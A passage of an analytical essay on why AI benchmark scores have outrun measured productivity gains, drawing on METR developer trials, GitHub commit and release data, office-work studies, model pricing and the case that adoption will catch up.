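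| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial suggests that AI had started to save time, but both intervals include zero. Becker and colleagues also consider the estimates unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some didn't take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

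This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut the time by 10% on six and by 60% on the other four, saving 30% overall. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR (2026) thinks the true effect was probably larger than its estimates, but can't tell from the data how much larger. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some off for reasons unrelated to AI.

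In a reanalysis titled *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates that AI sped up work by 6% overall but by 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large benefit. This supports the view that the tasks developers withheld mattered, since those may have benefited even more.

METR's newest design avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. In a small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

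Of these studies, the pilot comes closest to testing whether a better score means faster work. Fable 5, which helped people more than Opus 4.6 did in the pilot, also scored higher on RLI (15.8% against 4.2%), although part of that gap came from a better harness. But the pilot used only one task, making a script faster, which suits AI unusually well because anyone can time the result.

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than the effects measured in the 2025 trials. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value because a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, for example, but the project may not have needed one. METR is sceptical even of the lower figures, because developers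 in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

AI developers are probably the firms best placed to benefit from AI. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*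 (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### More code, but few more releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked software further towards its users. They combined public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's data on when more than 100,000 developers started using AI tools, then matched each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Because developers chose when to start, this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial, but the sample is large and the researchers found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption.

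Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone increased their commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. They worked on 50% more projects but released finished software only 30% more often.

Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that AI sped up writing code while people still had to review it and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for human effort. A simplified version of their model shows why this matters. Let X be the amount of code, H the human work on review and release, and Y the finished software, each compared with its level before AI. If code and human work have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, then

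Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.

| Code written | Human review and release work | Finished software |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | Unchanged | 1.21 times as much |
| 2.8 times as much | Unchanged | 1.24 times as much |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 1.26 times as much |
| 2.8 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 1.80 times as much |

In this example, a model that wrote unlimited code would produce hardly more finished software than one that doubled the amount of code written. A large rise in coding scores could therefore leave a firm's output almost unchanged until review also gets faster.

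Demirer and colleagues found an increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need longer to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that firms write for themselves, where AI may be more valuable because somebody already wants the program.

### Evidence from office work

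There is less evidence from offices, and it is older. Demirer and colleagues' review of earlier research includes studies of customer support, law, consulting and writing. Most found productivity gains of 15% to 50% on particular tasks, but the tools were mainly chatbots and autocomplete. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, in which consultants worked faster with GPT-4 but made more mistakes, also tested that earlier generation of tools.

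In a 2025 field experiment, Dillon and colleagues gave workers an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. According to Johnston and colleagues, the tool saved individuals a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more tasks or different ones. Unless workers use the saved time for such tasks, the only result may be shorter workdays, which they may value a great deal.

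In OpenAI's 2025 report, business users said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day. The figures come from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, according to LeadDev's *OpenAI report* (2025). METR's experience with developers suggests that such self-reported estimates may be too high.

AI can speed up individual tasks a lot and still save a worker only a modest amount of time each day. A worker who does 30% of an eight-hour day's work 1.5 times as fast saves about 48 minutes, because 144 minutes of work takes 96. The savings grow only if AI gets better at those tasks or the worker finds more tasks to give it, and benchmarks measure only the first.

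Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on real jobs at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model that falls short of that standard can still save its users time, so the result is stronger evidence against replacing staff than against giving them the models to use.

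### Why use and output fall short of the scores

Missing context probably accounts for much of the gap. A benchmark gives the model the files it needs, but in an office much of that information is in company systems or in someone's head. Each week, 21% of users at OpenAI's most active business customers use plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. The figures for skills, which are reusable written instructions, are 19% and 3%. These comparisons don't prove that plugins cause heavier use, since keen users are more likely to install them, but they fit the finding that GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the prompt left out context.

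Connecting an agent to a firm's systems takes work that no benchmark score measures. OpenAI now describes itself as a deployment company as well as a research company, and works with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini to connect its agents to customers' systems. It would have little reason to do this if customers needed only access to a high-scoring model.

Human review is the best-documented limit on gains in output, though it explains less about why people don't use AI in the first place. The gains shrink between commits and releases, as one would expect if review were the bottleneck. This explanation also fits GDPval's savings formula, in which review time limits the speedup, and METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

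Liability is a plausible reason for lawyers' slow start, but there is less evidence for it. OpenAI's legal staff also have professional duties, and they went from almost no use of Codex to heavy use in about four months, so the duties themselves don't prevent heavy use. But an outside law firm has more to lose, because a client can sue it or leave. To separate the effect of liability from that of missing context, researchers would need to compare in-house and outside lawyers who have the same tools and access to similar documents.

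Price has a clearer effect on which model a firm chooses than on whether it uses AI. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees say that American firms choose Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap and easy to customise. Selland's data on OpenRouter also show a strong preference for cheap models. A firm that picks a cheaper model over the top-scoring one may still have used benchmarks to confirm that the cheaper one was good enough.

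Buyers have gained less from falling AI prices than list prices suggest. Zhu (2026) calculates in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of AI of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use many more tokens. A customer pays the same for a task if a new model costs half as much per token but uses twice as many tokens.

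OpenAI employees can use as much AI as they like, so price doesn't limit their use. They also have training sessions, colleagues who share what works, and managers who want them to use AI. The Codex study can't separate these influences, so the employees' heavy use doesn't show how much price limits use elsewhere. It does show that the influences together matter a great deal, since the models were the same as those available elsewhere.

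### The case that adoption will catch up

Even if all of this evidence is correct, the scores may still predict what firms eventually do with AI. OpenAI argued in December 2025 that technologies such as steam engines and semiconductors created significant economic value after firms had turned their capabilities into widespread uses, and that AI at work appeared to be entering that phase. Friar adds that better and cheaper models make more work worth doing, such as fixing a process that once needed too much of a specialist's time. A benchmark of existing jobs would not measure that kind of growth.

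Johnston and colleagues give the example of electric motors. Many factories first replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept everything else as it was. The bigger gains came decades later, when factories spread small motors around the building and rearranged the work. Rearranging office work should be quicker, because firms can try out an agent without rebuilding a factory.

The speed of change inside OpenAI is the best evidence for this view. Its engineers already used Codex for more than half of their AI output in January 2026, and its lawyers passed that point in the spring. Johnston and colleagues say use at customer organisations in mid-2026 looked much like use at OpenAI in the second half of 2025. If customers follow the same path, most of their office staff could be delegating work to agents by some time in 2027.

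Other organizations may not adopt AI the way OpenAI's staff have. OpenAI's staff know the models unusually well, and many of them work on the systems behind them, while a hospital has to deal with privacy rules and old software while caring for patients. The comparison with electricity is also selective, since people remember the technologies that eventually spread. Even heavy use would not show how much output had grown. Developers are years ahead of lawyers in using AI, but their releases have grown far less than their code.

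Nobody can disprove the lag view without a deadline, because any gap between scores and use could close later. But OpenAI could test a prediction of this view with data it already has. If adoption is merely slow, departments where GPT-5.6 improved a lot but use grew little should catch up over the next year or two, and the correlation of 0.34 should rise as Mokski and Sarkar extend the period they study. If the correlation stays low across more departments and a longer period, the obstacles probably differ between kinds of work in ways that GDPval doesn't measure.
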